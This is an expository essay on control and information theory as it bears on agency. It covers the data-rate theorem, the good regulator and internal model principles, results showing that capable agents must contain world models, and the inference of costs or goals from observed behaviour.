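Wentworth conjectured that a system can gain at most one bit of optimization by observing one more bit. To measure optimization, he imagined giving the system a random goal and measuring how much the outcome would reveal about that goal. This measure is close to the empowerment of a system that can observe something before it acts.

The example of the bit that a controller can flip fits the conjecture. If the controller can't observe the bit, the outcome is random whatever the goal. Observing it lets the controller choose the outcome, so 1 bit of observation adds 1 bit of optimization.

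But Wentworth, building on suggestions from commenters, found a counterexample. Suppose a 50-bit password protects a channel that can carry a million bits. A system that knows the password conveys a million bits, while one without it gets a message through with probability 2⁻⁵⁰ and so conveys about a billionth of a bit on average. Even a single bit of information can add hundreds of bits of capacity. If a channel delivers a thousand-bit number only when the number's last bit matches a hidden bit, seeing the hidden bit raises the channel's capacity from about 500 bits to 999.

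In that example, one bit of observation roughly doubles the optimization. The informal argument that this is typical is that a system that can't see a fair hidden bit can guess it and be right half the time, so it should achieve about half of what it could if it saw the bit. Doubling can't be the exact rule, though, because the optimization of the controller that flips a bit goes from zero to one.

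This is consistent with the Touchette–Lloyd theorem, because the theorem concerns how far one policy narrows down the outcome, while Wentworth's measure concerns how many different outcomes a system can produce on demand. In the password example, a blind system leaves the output blank almost every time, so the output's entropy is close to zero even though the system has no information.

*One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization* shows that one bit of observation can still unlock any amount of optimization in a world with reversible laws, where no process can erase a bit. Its model world is a string of bits, and the laws are a list of operations on particular positions. A lock can't write a message over its target, because that would erase what was there, but it can swap the two.

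However, the system also has to know how the lock works. In a world of 1,024 bits, specifying a position takes 10 bits. The simplest lock compares two positions and swaps two others, so describing it takes 40 bits for each bit of the target, or 4,000 bits for a 100-bit target. That is far more than the optimization gained. But regular laws make large effects possible with little knowledge. Here the same operation repeats a hundred times, so a compressed description needs only 47 bits.

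As with the two buttons, most of the optimization was already in the world before the system observed anything. A large effect is therefore not evidence that the system had much information. A burglar who opens a safe on the first attempt almost certainly knew the combination, but the combination might be 20 bits regardless of what the safe contains.

### The data-rate theorem

If deviations grow on their own, a controller must keep receiving information just to stop its uncertainty about the state from growing. Suppose the next state is x′ = 4x + u, where u is the control action, and the controller knows the current state x to within an interval of width 1. One step later, the interval has a width of 4. No action can narrow it, because an action shifts every point in it by the same amount. If the sensor then sends 2 bits, enough to identify which quarter of the interval contains the state,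 the width returns to 1. With only 1 bit per step, the width would double at each step.

The *data-rate theorem* generalizes this. In the form given by Braslavsky, Middleton and Freudenberg in *Feedback Stabilization over SNR Constrained Channels* (2003), a controller can stabilize a linear system over a digital link if and only if the link's rate R, in bits per step, satisfies

R > Σ log₂ |λᵢ|, summed over the eigenvalues λᵢ of A with |λᵢ| ≥ 1

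The eigenvalues are the factors by which deviations grow or shrink in different directions. If deviations quadruple in one direction, double in another and halve in a third, the link has to carry more than 3 bits per step. The third direction requires no information, but it doesn't reduce the total either.

The Touchette–Lloyd theorem gives the same limit for the system whose deviations quadruple. Under any blind policy, the entropy rises by at least 2 bits per step, so B is −2. A controller that keeps the entropy constant has a drop of zero and therefore needs at least 2 bits of information per step.

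Touchette and Lloyd tested this reasoning on the logistic map, a simple chaotic system. At one setting, small deviations grow by about 50% per step, so the interval to which a controller confines the state must be at least 1.5 times as wide as the smallest difference its sensor can detect. In simulations of about 10,000 trajectories, the controller came close to this limit when its sensor rounded the readings, but fell well short when the readings contained Gaussian noise.

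Disturbances raise the requirement slightly. *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system* (Kostina, Peres and colleagues, 2018) considers a controller that receives one of M possible messages at each step. If deviations grow by a factor of a, the smallest M that works is a rounded down, plus one. When deviations quadruple, the controller needs five possible messages, because four would only offset the growth, leaving no room for disturbances. If the disturbances never exceed 0.1 in either direction, five are enough to keep the state within 0.5 of the target.

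If there is no limit on the disturbances, one of them will eventually push the state out of any fixed range. For systems with a growth factor below 2, Kostina and colleagues solve this with one bit per step. The sensor normally uses the bit to report which side of the target the state is on. Every so often, it instead reports whether the state is still within the expected range. If it isn't, the controller stops acting while the sensor checks larger and larger ranges until it finds the state.

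A link's average data rate doesn't determine whether control is possible. *Data Rate Theorem for Stabilization Over Time-Varying Feedback Channels* (Minero, Franceschetti and colleagues, 2009) studies links whose rate varies at random. If each step without a message multiplies the controller's squared error by sixteen, and the link fails at random on one step in ten, the average squared error grows without limit, even if the link carries unlimited information the rest of the time. For noisy links, *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization* therefore uses *anytime capacity*, which is stricter than ordinary capacity because it requires errors about each past message to become steadily less likely as more signals arrive.

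The data-rate theorem has an advantage over the other results for an outside observer, because its limit depends only on the plant. The observer doesn't need to know anything about the controller's goal except that it keeps the system stable. According to *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019), the same formula applies to holding a nonlinear system at an equilibrium, using the growth rates close to that point. For example, balancing a weight on top of a one-metre rod takes at least 4.5 bits per second, and on a 25-centimetre rod it takes at least 9. Anyone who keeps the rod upright must be receiving information at that rate or faster, by sight or touch.

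The heated room is stable, since deviations shrink to 0.8 of their size each hour, so the theorem doesn't require any information. But it takes information to hold the room closer to 20°C than constant heating would. If random Gaussian disturbances with a variance of 1 affect the temperature every hour, the temperature has a variance of 2.78 under constant heating and 1.19 under the feedback heater.

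The latest disturbance accounts for 1 of that 1.19, so only 0.19 can be left over from the hour before. Deviations shrink to 0.8 of their size each hour, which multiplies their variance by 0.64, so the heater's information about the earlier temperature must have left a variance of at most about 0.30. Reducing a Gaussian variance from 1.19 to 0.30, a quarter of its size, takes 1 bit of information. An observer who knows how fast the room loses heat and how large the disturbances are can therefore infer from temperature records alone that the heater is receiving at least 1 bit per hour about the room.

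## Whether a good controller must contain a model

A heater can receive 1 bit per hour about the room without storing that information or using it to predict anything. A controller has a model only if it represents the state of the system outside it or how that state changes. According to several theorems, good control requires a model, but the meaning of "model" differs greatly among them.

### Estimating first, then acting

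The best controller for the standard *linear-quadratic-Gaussian* problem plainly has a model. In this problem, the dynamics are linear, the costs are quadratic and the noise is Gaussian. One example adds a random disturbance and a sensor error, each with a variance of 1, to the earlier problem with dynamics x′ = x + u and a cost of x² + u² per step. The best controller then has two parts. A Kalman filter predicts the state from its last estimate and the last action, then moves 61.8% of the way from that prediction to the new reading. A regulator multiplies this new estimate by −0.618 to get the action, as it would if the estimate were certain to be right.

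Engineers call this division the *separation principle*. Both the filter and the regulator depend on the dynamics, but only the filter depends on the noise and only the regulator depends on the costs. If the variance of the sensor error rises to 12, the filter moves the estimate only 25% of the way to each reading, and the regulator stays the same. If the weight on effort rises to 12 instead, the regulator multiplies the estimate by −0.25, and the filter stays the same. The estimate resembles a belief, and the costs resemble a desire.

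The two parts need not exist separately in the device. If the filter moves a share L of the way to each reading and the regulator multiplies by −K, the next action is

u′ = (1 − K)(1 − L)u − KLy′

where u is the last action and y′ the new reading. A device can follow this rule by storing nothing but its last action. Swapping K and L also leaves the rule unchanged, so the controller with the poor sensor and the controller with the high cost of effort behave identically. Both take 0.29 of the last action and subtract 0.15 times the new reading. Nobody could tell from their responses which one distrusts its sensor and which one avoids effort.

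The separation principle fails when actions affect what the controller can learn. For example, a controller whose wiring might be reversed makes a small test movement to find out, so its best action depends on more than its current estimate.

In 1968, Hans Witsenhausen showed that the principle can fail even with linear dynamics, quadratic costs and Gaussian noise, if two controllers don't share their information. In his counterexample, a state starts at a random value with a standard deviation of, say, 5. The first controller measures it exactly and can move it, at a cost of 0.04 times the square of the movement. The second then gets a reading with an error variance of 1 and has to cancel the state, at a cost equal to the square of whatever remains. The best linear rules have a total cost of 0.96. The total falls to about 0.37 if the first controller instead moves the state to −4 or +4,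 whichever is nearer, because the second can then almost always tell which it is. The movement serves partly to inform the second controller, so it makes no sense to divide the pair into an estimator and a regulator.

### The good regulator theorem

The general claim that control requires a model goes back to Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby's 1970 paper, *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. Thobani reconstructs the argument in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*. The system's state, S, and the regulator's action, R, together determine an outcome, Z. A regulator is good if it makes the entropy of Z as low as possible.

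Suppose the regulator sometimes produces one outcome and sometimes another in the same state. Always producing whichever of the two is more common overall would lower the entropy of the outcomes, so a good regulator produces a single outcome in each state. Several actions may lead to that outcome, but the simplest regulator always uses the same one. Its action is then a function of the state, and Conant and Ashby call this function a model.

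As Thobani points out, the proof shows that some good regulator is a function of the state, not that every good regulator is. A regulator that picks at random among equally effective actions does just as well and may be easier to build. The function can also be constant. In Thobani's example, the ground slopes so that a golf ball rolls into the hole whatever the angle of the putter. A putter fixed at 63 degrees is a perfect regulator, and its angle is a function of the hole's location, but it doesn't model anything. The regulator in the theorem also observes the whole state, so it has nothing to infer, and its "model" is just a deterministic policy.

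Wentworth (2021), in *Selection Theorems*, mentions his repair of the theorem, called "Gooder Regulator". In this version, the regulator receives data about the state instead of seeing it directly, stores a summary in memory, and only then learns which of many tasks it has to perform. The memory is an *information bottleneck* because the data can affect the action only through it. If the tasks are varied enough, the memory of an optimal regulator must determine the probability of every possible state given the data, and the smallest sufficient memory contains only those probabilities.

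The earlier example of a sudden drop on the thermometer shows why the variety of tasks matters. After the drop, the probability that a window is open is 47%. If the regulator's only task is to bet at even odds on whether the window is open, it needs to store only the fact that the probability is below a half. If it might later have to bet at any odds, it has to store the exact probability, because some bets are worth taking if the probability is 48% but not if it is 47%.

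This repair shows that the regulator needs a belief about the hidden state, which is much closer to what people usually mean by a model. But it applies only to regulators that are optimal on a very wide range of tasks, and the belief is about what the state is, not how it changes.

*The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) replaces entropy with the length of the shortest program that produces a system's output. A regulator is good if that program is shorter with the regulator than without it. The larger the reduction, the more the theory favours pairs of world and regulator that share a lot of structure. This version applies to a single run and needs no probabilities. But nobody can compute the shortest program in general, and a simple output, like a low-entropy one, doesn't show that the regulator has reached its goal.

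### Cancelling a constant disturbance

The *internal model principle* of control theory concerns dynamics, and the heated room is a simple example. The feedback heater supplies 2 degrees of heat an hour, plus 0.4 for each degree below 20°C. The constant 2 degrees are enough to hold the room at 20°C when it is 10°C outdoors. If the outdoor temperature falls to 5°C and stays there, the room loses 3 degrees an hour at 20°C, so it settles at 18.33°C. Doubling the response to 0.8 per degree reduces the error from 1.67°C to 1°C, but no finite response removes it.

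An *integrator* does remove it, by replacing the fixed 2 degrees with a stored number m that starts at 2 and rises each hour by 0.2 for each degree the room is below 20°C.

| Hours after the drop | Room without integrator | Room with integrator | Stored number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 | 2 |
| 2 | 18.60 | 18.60 | 2.20 |
| 4 | 18.38 | 18.94 | 2.75 |
| 6 | 18.34 | 19.70 | 3.10 |
| 8 | 18.33 | 20.15 | 3.16 |
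| 12 | 18.33 | 20.12 | 3.01 |

The stored number can stop changing only when the room is at exactly 20°C, and it then equals the heat that the room loses each hour. The number settles at 2 when the outdoor temperature is 10°C, at 3 when it is 5°C and at 4 when it is 0°C. The heater has no outdoor thermometer, but someone could work out the outdoor temperature from the stored number.

Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham proved the general result for linear systems in 1976. If a controller works from the error and drives it to zero, and would still do so after small changes in the plant, then the controller must contain a copy of the dynamics that generate the disturbance. An integrator is such a copy for a constant disturbance, because its stored number also stays constant when the error is zero. If the outdoor temperature rises and falls every day, the controller also needs an oscillator with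 a period of 24 hours.

The principle would fail without the requirement that the controller keep working when the plant changes. A heater with an outdoor thermometer could supply exactly the right heat without storing anything if its designer knew how fast the room leaked. But if the room lost a quarter of the temperature difference every hour instead of a fifth, this heater would leave it at 18.85°C, while the integrator would still bring it to 20°C. The principle requires a model of only the disturbance, and the integrator contains no description of the room.

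Wonham later proved an abstract version that doesn't require linearity. It describes the source of disturbances as an *exosystem* that evolves by itself, and Thobani lists its four assumptions:

- The exosystem's state determines the states of the controller and the plant.
- The full sequence of controller states reveals where the exosystem started.
- The system stays in a set of good states, or approaches it.
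- While the system is in a good state, the controller's next state depends only on its present one.

The last assumption reflects the idea that an error-driven controller receives no signal when there is no error. The assumptions imply that each exosystem state has its own controller state, so the controller's changes mirror the exosystem's.

To prove this, suppose that two exosystem states corresponded to the same controller state. Since the controller now evolves by itself, its future states would be identical in both cases. But the sequence of controller states determines the exosystem's state, so the two exosystem states must be the same.

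### Whether behaviour implies structure

In Wentworth's terms, a *selection theorem* is a result about what kinds of agents a process such as evolution, market competition or machine learning tends to produce. *Selection Theorems* proposes looking for results about what an agent's parts are, how they connect, and how they relate to the physical material the agent is made of. For example, animals that stay in one place don't usually develop brains, and Wentworth asks whether this could become a general theorem about agents. Wentworth also counts the coherence theorems as selection theorems. These show that any strategy that no other strategy beats outright is equivalent to maximizing expected utility, but they reveal little about what happens inside the agent.

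Researchers at Dovetail have examined whether the internal model principle could be a selection theorem. They want to know when behaving like an agent implies being built like one, with a world model, a search process and some representation of values. They conclude that the principle in its abstract form doesn't show that agent-like behavior implies this structure.

One reason is that the principle covers only the good states. Optimization means getting from bad states to good ones, so an optimizer needs to represent the bad states too. Another is that the match between controller and exosystem is only a correlation, whereas a model that an agent relies on should change when the world does. Two accurate clocks in different towns match, but if someone moves the hands of one, the other doesn't respond.

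The requirement that the controller evolve by itself is another problem, because real controllers keep making small corrections for errors that never quite reach zero. If the environment is random, a deterministic controller that receives no signals can't stay matched to it. The abstract version also doesn't require the controller to affect the world.

In 2026, a Dovetail fellow published a revision that simplifies the principle and then replaces it. The conclusion follows immediately from assuming that each state of the whole system has its own controller state, because relabelling a system's states preserves its dynamics. The abstract principle therefore works better as a definition of an internal model than as evidence that controllers have one.

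The revision instead uses what the controller would do next in each state to draw conclusions about how the whole system evolves. Suppose a token has a position, and a controller has a setting of −1, 0 or +1, which is added to the position at each step. The controller always chooses its next setting to move the token towards 0. Consider five combinations of position and setting: (0, 0), (1, −1), (−1, +1), (2, −1) and (−2, +1). If we know only that the system never leaves this set, there are 5⁵, or 3,125, possible laws of motion. If we also know the controller's next setting in each combination, only four remain. For example, the next setting from (1, −1) is 0, so the system must move to (0, 0), the only combination with that setting.

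This version covers bad states as well as good ones, and it includes the controller's influence on the world. But it is still a definition, and it applies equally to a controller that always pushes the token the wrong way. Turning it into a selection theorem would require showing that better controllers reveal more about the system, which the revision leaves for later work.

### Springs, rocks and thermostats

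Thobani objects that a system can satisfy the assumptions of the internal model principle without containing a model. One example is the suspension of a bicycle on bumpy ground that gradually levels out. Each height of the ground under the wheel gives the spring a different length, and when the ground is level, the spring stays the same length. With the spring as the controller and the ground as the exosystem, all four assumptions hold. But the spring matches the ground only because the ground is pushing on it, so nobody could take the bicycle away and use the spring to predict how the height of the ground will change.

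One could rule this out by requiring that the exosystem no longer affect the controller once regulation is perfect. Thobani therefore gives another example, a rock on a beach where high and low waves alternate. A high first wave throws the rock permanently up the beach, and a low one drags it to the seabed. The rock also emits radiation at regular intervals, which serves as a clock. The rock's location shows whether the first wave was high, and the clock shows how many waves have come since. Together they determine the height of the present wave, so the rock meets the principle's criteria for a model of the waves.

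Thobani gives two reasons for denying that the rock contains a genuine model. First, the rock doesn't use the match for anything. Second, in general, the only way to group the clock's states to match the waves may be an endless list that no one could write without already knowing the waves. The second reason is weak in this example, because odd and even hours are easy to tell apart. The first is more convincing. Thobani proposes that a model must make predictions that an agent can use to guide its behaviour.

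By this standard, the integrator has a better claim to containing a model than the rock does. Its stored number determines how much heat the room gets. If someone disconnected the indoor thermometer, the heater would keep supplying the right amount until the weather changed. The original feedback heater stores nothing, so it seems to have no model, even though it brings the room back to 20°C on a 10°C day.

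### Beliefs that an observer can ascribe

*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) responds to such cases by changing what it means to have a model. Its theorem covers any deterministic agent and environment that affect each other in discrete steps. An observer chooses which combinations of agent state and environment state count as good. The agent is a good regulator if some of these good combinations form a *regulating set*, which the system never leaves once inside.

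The observer can then ascribe beliefs to the agent. In a given agent state, the agent "believes" that the environment is in one of the states paired with that agent state in the regulating set. Virgo and colleagues prove that these beliefs change consistently, meaning that after each action and sensor reading, the new belief includes every state the environment could now be in, given the old belief, the action and the reading. It may include other states, because the agent is allowed to forget. The beliefs also imply that the goal is being met. Conversely, any agent to which an observer can ascribe such beliefs about its actual environment is a good regulator.

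For example, suppose a room warms by 1°C a minute with the heater on and cools by 1°C a minute with it off, and a thermostat switches the heater off at 21°C and on at 19°C. The system then cycles through four combinations: on at 19°C, on at 20°C, off at 21°C and off at 20°C. The thermostat's "belief" is therefore that the room is at 19 or 20°C when the heater is on, and at 20 or 21°C when it is off. When the heater is on, this implies a reading of 20 or 21°C a minute later. If the reading is 21°C, the thermostat switches the heater off, and its "belief" then includes 21°C.

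The theorem applies even to a doorstop, Virgo and colleagues' example of a trivial case. A doorstop has only one state, so its beliefs never change. A detective, whose beliefs change with every clue, is at the other extreme. The paper doesn't define a scale between them, but mutual information is one candidate. Over its cycle, the thermostat's state carries half a bit of information about the temperature, while the doorstop's state carries none about its surroundings.

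This theorem needs far weaker assumptions than the internal model principle, but its conclusion is weaker too. The observer chooses what counts as the agent, what the goal is and which regulating set to use, and choosing a different regulating set changes the beliefs attributed to the agent. Virgo and colleagues accept that these beliefs belong to the observer as much as to the agent. Since every good regulator has a model in this sense, finding one provides no further evidence about how the regulator works.

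### Models that success on many tasks requires

Other recent theorems start from an agent's competence at many tasks and derive that it has knowledge of the environment that the observer didn't put there. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) consider an agent that receives a goal and acts to achieve it. A goal can be a sequence of up to n subgoals, or a choice between such sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine or fetch an engineer. The agent has a *failure rate* of at most δ if its chance of achieving each goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

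We can infer what such an agent must have learned from its choices. For example, if a repair works in 70% of attempts, the agent could be asked to bet in advance on whether ten attempts will produce "at most k successes" or "more than k". The chance of more than six successes is 65%, and the chance of at most seven is 62%, so an optimal agent bets on "more than k" up to k = 6 and on "at most k" from k = 7. The point where it switches shows that the success rate is about 0.7, and a longer series of attempts gives a more precise estimate.

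Richens and colleagues prove that such questions recover the probability P of every transition in the environment, with an error of at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

For a transition with a probability of 0.5, an agent that performs optimally on goals of depth 51 reveals the probability to within 0.1. Reducing the error to 0.01 takes a depth of 5,001. An agent that fails half the time still reveals the probability to within 0.14 at a depth of 51, so even an unreliable agent must contain a fairly accurate model if its goals are deep enough. Rare events are an exception, because for a transition with a probability of 0.001, the error at a depth of 51 can be about six times the probability itself.

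The theorem assumes a finite environment that the agent observes fully, where it can get from any state to any other and the transition probabilities never change. It also assumes that the agent's choices are not random. *Myopic* agents, which pursue only goals that their next action must achieve, need no model, because their choices may reveal nothing about any transition probability. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, every trained agent failed completely on some goals, so the theorem did not guarantee that the recovered probabilities would be accurate. They were still accurate on average, and their error fell with depth at about the rate the theorem predicts.

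The model that the theorem recovers describes the real environment, unlike the beliefs that Virgo and colleagues ascribe. It also differs from the results of classical representation theorems, which can assign a utility function and beliefs even to an agent that acts at random. If the agent is competent only by the standards of its own mistaken model, asking the same questions recovers that model instead.

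An agent can pursue many goals in one environment without knowing how to cope with a different one. Richens and colleagues compare their result with Richens and Everitt's earlier theorem that an agent that adapts to enough changes in its environment must have learned a causal model. Transition probabilities alone may not show which of two simultaneous variables causes the other, so an agent could achieve every goal in its usual environment without knowing what would happen if someone altered one of them.

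Two 2026 papers relax these assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that can't see everything or that act at random, and shows that less general agents also contain enough information to recover a model. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) removes the explicit goal. Its agent observes only its own history, so anything it knows about the world has to be in its memory.

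*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires only that an agent do well on average over a set of bets. The agent's *regret* on a bet is the fraction of the best possible chance of winning that it gives up. If an event is 80% likely, betting against it gives a regret of 0.75, so an agent with an average regret of 0.03 on such bets can bet the wrong way at most 4% of the time. If the event is 51% likely, the same average regret allows the agent to bet the wrong way up to 77% of the time. Unless enough of the bets are far from even, then, low regret doesn't show that an agent can predict.

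The same reasoning shows what an agent must remember. Suppose a camera shows only the position of a cart, and the cart reaches the same position once while moving right and once while moving left. Its motion is noisy, so the probability that it will be further right a second later is 80% in the first case and 20% in the second. An agent whose memory is the same in both cases has to bet the same way in both, so its average regret is at least 0.375. Any agent with lower regret must therefore remember something about the velocity. Earlier results showed that an optimal controller can work from a belief about the hidden state, and Nayebi shows that an agent needs some of the distinctions in such a belief to achieve low regret.

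Bets at even odds show only whether the agent treats an event as more likely than not. To recover the probability, Nayebi lets the agent choose between betting on the event and entering a lottery, and varies the lottery's known chance of winning. If the agent chooses perfectly with ten different lotteries, the recovered probabilities have a typical error of at most 0.05. If its average regret is 0.01, the typical error is at most 0.15. Such choices could also distinguish the two controllers that behaved identically at the start of this section, if those controllers could make them. When both take the same action, the controller that avoids effort has an estimate two and a half times as large as the one that distrusts its sensor.

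These results concern only what the tasks test. As Nayebi puts it, no theorem can show that an agent must distinguish states that its goals never test. A thermostat with one task can therefore do well with almost no memory, but an agent that must succeed at thousands of different tasks needs more.

| Result | Systems covered | What they must have |
|---|---|---|
| Conant and Ashby | The simplest regulators among those that minimize entropy | A fixed action for each state |
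| Wentworth's repair | Regulators that are optimal on a wide range of tasks | The probabilities of the hidden states |
| Francis and Wonham | Linear controllers that remove an error completely, even if the plant changes slightly | The dynamics of the disturbance |
| Virgo and colleagues | Any deterministic system that stays in good states | Beliefs that an observer can ascribe, possibly trivial |
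| Richens and colleagues | Agents that are competent at long sequences of goals in a world they observe fully | Transition probabilities that someone can recover from their choices |
| Nayebi | Agents with low average regret on bets, even if they don't observe everything | Memory of the distinctions that the bets test |

Even the regret-based theorems don't show that an agent *uses* a model to plan. Richens and colleagues state that theirs proves only that the policy encodes one. A lookup table with the best answer to every question would encode the same transition probabilities without predicting anything, but it would be large. For an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, the table would need about 100,000 entries to answer the either-or questions for series of 50 attempts, while a model needs only 2,000 probabilities. Limits on memory would therefore favour a model, which makes them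 a natural assumption to add to a selection theorem.

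## Reading a goal off behaviour

The theorems about capable agents start from a set of goals and derive what the agent must know. Someone watching an unfamiliar system has the reverse problem, because they see its behaviour and must infer its goal, if it has one. In control theory, *inverse optimal control* is the problem of finding the cost functions for which an observed policy would be optimal.

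### Every policy is optimal for something

Without limits on the costs, inverse optimal control always has a worthless answer, because any policy is optimal under a cost of 0 for whatever it prescribes and 1 for anything else. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* gives the example of a creature that only twitches, and so maximizes a utility function that rewards twitching.

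Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, used this observation against some arguments that advanced AI must pursue goals. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* summarizes his reasoning in one step. Since any behaviour maximizes some utility function, and not all behaviour is goal-directed, maximizing some utility function doesn't make a system goal-directed. The comment accepts this logic but argues that Shah overlooks a connection between consistent preferences and goals.

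The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem seems to avoid the problem, because some preferences have no utility function. *There are no coherence theorems* points out that the theorem holds in both directions, so if an agent's preferences violate any of the four axioms (completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity), we cannot represent the agent as maximizing expected utility.

Suppose someone holding a cup of tea pays a penny to swap it for coffee, another to swap the coffee for cocoa, and a third to swap the cocoa for tea. They end up with tea again, three pennies poorer. No utility function over drinks and money fits these choices, because it would have to rank coffee above tea, cocoa above coffee and tea above cocoa.

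But this depends on what counts as an outcome. If outcomes are whole histories, tea after three trades differs from tea at the start, and a utility function that favours the history with three trades fits the behaviour. No option then comes up twice, so no record of behaviour could violate transitivity. The theorem rules something out only if the same outcome can appear in several choices and the preferences cover choices the agent never faced.

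Some people defend the link between consistency and goals by arguing that evolution and machine learning select agents for their later results, and so tend to weed out agents that trade in circles. That is reasonable, but it depends on an assumption about the selection process and doesn't follow from the theorem.

### Gains that are optimal for no ordinary cost

Control theorists restrict the allowed cost functions so that calling a behaviour optimal is informative. Bellman and Kalaba (1963), in *An Inverse Problem in Dynamic Programming and Automatic Control*, asked which cost functions make a given policy optimal, and solved some simple cases. A year later, Kalman asked when a linear controller is optimal for some quadratic cost.

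The earlier worked example, with dynamics x′ = x + u, is enough to show what such a restriction does. Let the policy be u = −kx, where k is the *gain*, and allow any cost of the form qx² + ru² with q at least 0 and r above 0. If the cost-to-go is Px², the best action minimizes ru² + P(x + u)², so

k = P/(r + P)

Since P can't be negative and r is positive, k is at least 0 and less than 1. Substituting k into the Bellman equation gives q/r = k²/(1 − k). Every gain in this range is therefore optimal for some cost, and we can calculate from the gain how the controller weights deviation relative to effort. A gain of 0.618 means it weights them equally. The policy u = −0.1x, which did badly when the weights were equal, is optimal if effort has 90 times the weight of deviation.

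A gain of 1.5 also stabilizes the system, taking the state from 10 to −5, then to 2.5, then to −1.25. But it is not optimal for any of these costs. From 10, the controller pushes by −15 to reach −5. A push of −5 would reach +5, which has the same cost-to-go by symmetry, and the effort cost would be a ninth as large, so the smaller push is better whatever q and r are. An observer who sees the state change sign at every step can conclude that the controller isn't minimizing any cost of this form.

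A gain of exactly 1 fails more narrowly. Stopping slightly short of zero saves effort in proportion to the shortfall, while the penalty for the remaining deviation grows only with the square of the shortfall, so stopping a little short is always better.

The restriction excludes less in continuous time. If the controller sets the rate at which x changes, every positive gain k is optimal when q/r = k², because x approaches zero without jumping past it. *Inverse optimal control problem for linear discrete-time systems* gives a criterion for discrete-time systems with one input and discusses how they differ from continuous-time ones.

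### A contrived cost in disguise

The restriction also weakens if the cost can include a product of x and u. Zanon and Bemporad (2020), in *Constrained Controller and Observer Design by Inverse Optimality*, prove that every linear controller that stabilizes a linear system is then optimal for some *positive-definite* quadratic cost, one that is positive unless the state and the action are both zero. A gain of 1.5, for example, is optimal for the cost 4.5x² + 4xu + u². This looks like an ordinary cost, but it can be rewritten:

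4.5x² + 4xu + u² = 2(u + 1.5x)² + x² − x′²

Over many steps, each −x′² cancels the x² of the next step. If the state ends at zero, these terms add up to the square of the starting state, whatever the controller does. The controller can affect only the penalty for departing from u = −1.5x, so minimizing this cost is the same as minimizing the contrived cost.

Engineers often have a well-tuned linear controller and want to add limits on the states and actions without changing how it behaves when the limits don't apply. The software that enforces the limits needs a cost to minimize. For Zanon and Bemporad's purpose, any cost that makes the existing controller optimal will do.

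It would be convenient if genuine costs could not be rewritten in this way, but they can. The cost in the worked example is

x² + u² = 2.618(u + 0.618x)² + 1.618(x² − x′²)

Algebra alone therefore can't distinguish a genuine goal from a contrived one. The expression x² + u² is a more plausible description of a goal because someone could write it down without already knowing the policy.

How much the claim "this controller minimizes a cost" excludes depends on which costs are allowed:

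| Costs allowed | Gains that are optimal for at least one of them |
|---|---|
| Any function of x and u | All |
| Positive-definite quadratic costs, including a product of x and u | Between 0 and 2, which are all the gains that stabilize the system |
| qx² + ru² | From 0 up to but not including 1 |
| x² + u² | 0.618 |

### One policy, many costs

Even when a cost exists, it is never unique, because doubling it leaves the policy unchanged. With costs of the form qx² + ru², scaling is the only ambiguity here, since each gain fixes the ratio q/r. In the wider class, Zanon and Bemporad prove that infinitely many costs share the same optimal gain, and not all are multiples of one another. *Inverse Quadratic Optimal Control for Discrete-Time Linear Systems* (2018) treats the inverse problem as ill-posed if two different state costs lead to the same controlled system. *Continuous-Time Inverse Quadratic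 Optimal Control Problem* (2018) derives the whole set of costs that fit a given feedback rule. If no cost fits, it finds an approximate solution by minimizing the mismatch between controllers.

The ambiguity matters when the plant changes. The costs x² + 2u² and x² + 2xu + 3u² both have an optimal gain of 0.5. Suppose someone doubles the strength of the motor, so that x′ = x + 2u, and the controller learns of the change. The optimal gain is now 0.37 for the first cost and 0.41 for the second. A device that just follows the rule u = −0.5x would keep its gain of 0.5. An observer can therefore tell apart three systems that behaved identically before the change, but only if the observer can interfere with the plant.

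### Recovering costs in KL control

Inverse methods usually guess a cost function, solve the whole control problem, compare the solution with the data and then improve the guess. This is slow if the control problem is hard. Todorov found a way to avoid this guessing in KL control, where the cost of acting is the KL divergence of the controlled dynamics from the passive dynamics.

The optimal policy makes the transition from x to x′ with a probability proportional to p(x′|x)exp(−v(x′)), where p is the passive dynamics and v the cost-to-go. An observer who records K transitions, from x₁ to x₁′ and so on, can look for the v that makes them most probable. This means minimizing

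L(v) = Σ v(xₖ′) + Σ log [ Σ p(y|xₖ) exp(−v(y)) ]

where the outer sums run over the recorded transitions and the inner one over every possible next state y. L is *convex*, meaning that it is bowl-shaped, so a search that only moves downhill can't get stuck in a false minimum. With v known, Todorov's equation for z, which is exp(−v), gives the state costs q.

Suppose an observer sees 27 heads in 100 tosses of the coin that is fair unless someone biases it. The method gives heads a higher cost-to-go than tails by log(73/27), or 0.99, which is close to the true difference of 1. If the coin naturally landed heads 27% of the time, the same record would give a difference of 0, so the observer has to know the passive dynamics. The observer also learns nothing about states the system never visits. When Todorov inferred the costs-to-go of a simulated car on a hill, the resulting map had gaps wherever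 no recorded transition had landed.

Unlike the contrived cost, costs in this class depend only on the state, so some behaviour fits none of them. Suppose a token moves around a ring of three places, A, B and C. Its passive dynamics take it clockwise or anticlockwise with equal probability, but an observer sees it go clockwise nine times in ten from every place. From A, it moves to B rather than C by odds of 9 to 1, so B's cost-to-go must be log 9, or 2.2 nats, below C's. Likewise, C's must be 2.2 below A's, and A's must be 2.2 below B's. No numbers satisfy all three conditions, just as no utility function fits a person who trades tea for coffee, coffee for cocoa and cocoa for tea.

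If the observer applied Todorov's method anyway, with the same number of records from each place, the method would assign all three places the same cost-to-go. The best available explanation would then predict the behaviour no better than the passive dynamics do. This suggests asking how much better a goal predicts the behaviour than chance does, rather than whether a goal exists.

### Goal-directedness as predictive success

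MacDermott and colleagues base a measure on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in ascribing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict what it does. Their measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), is how much better than chance we can predict a system's choices by assuming that it is optimizing a given utility function.

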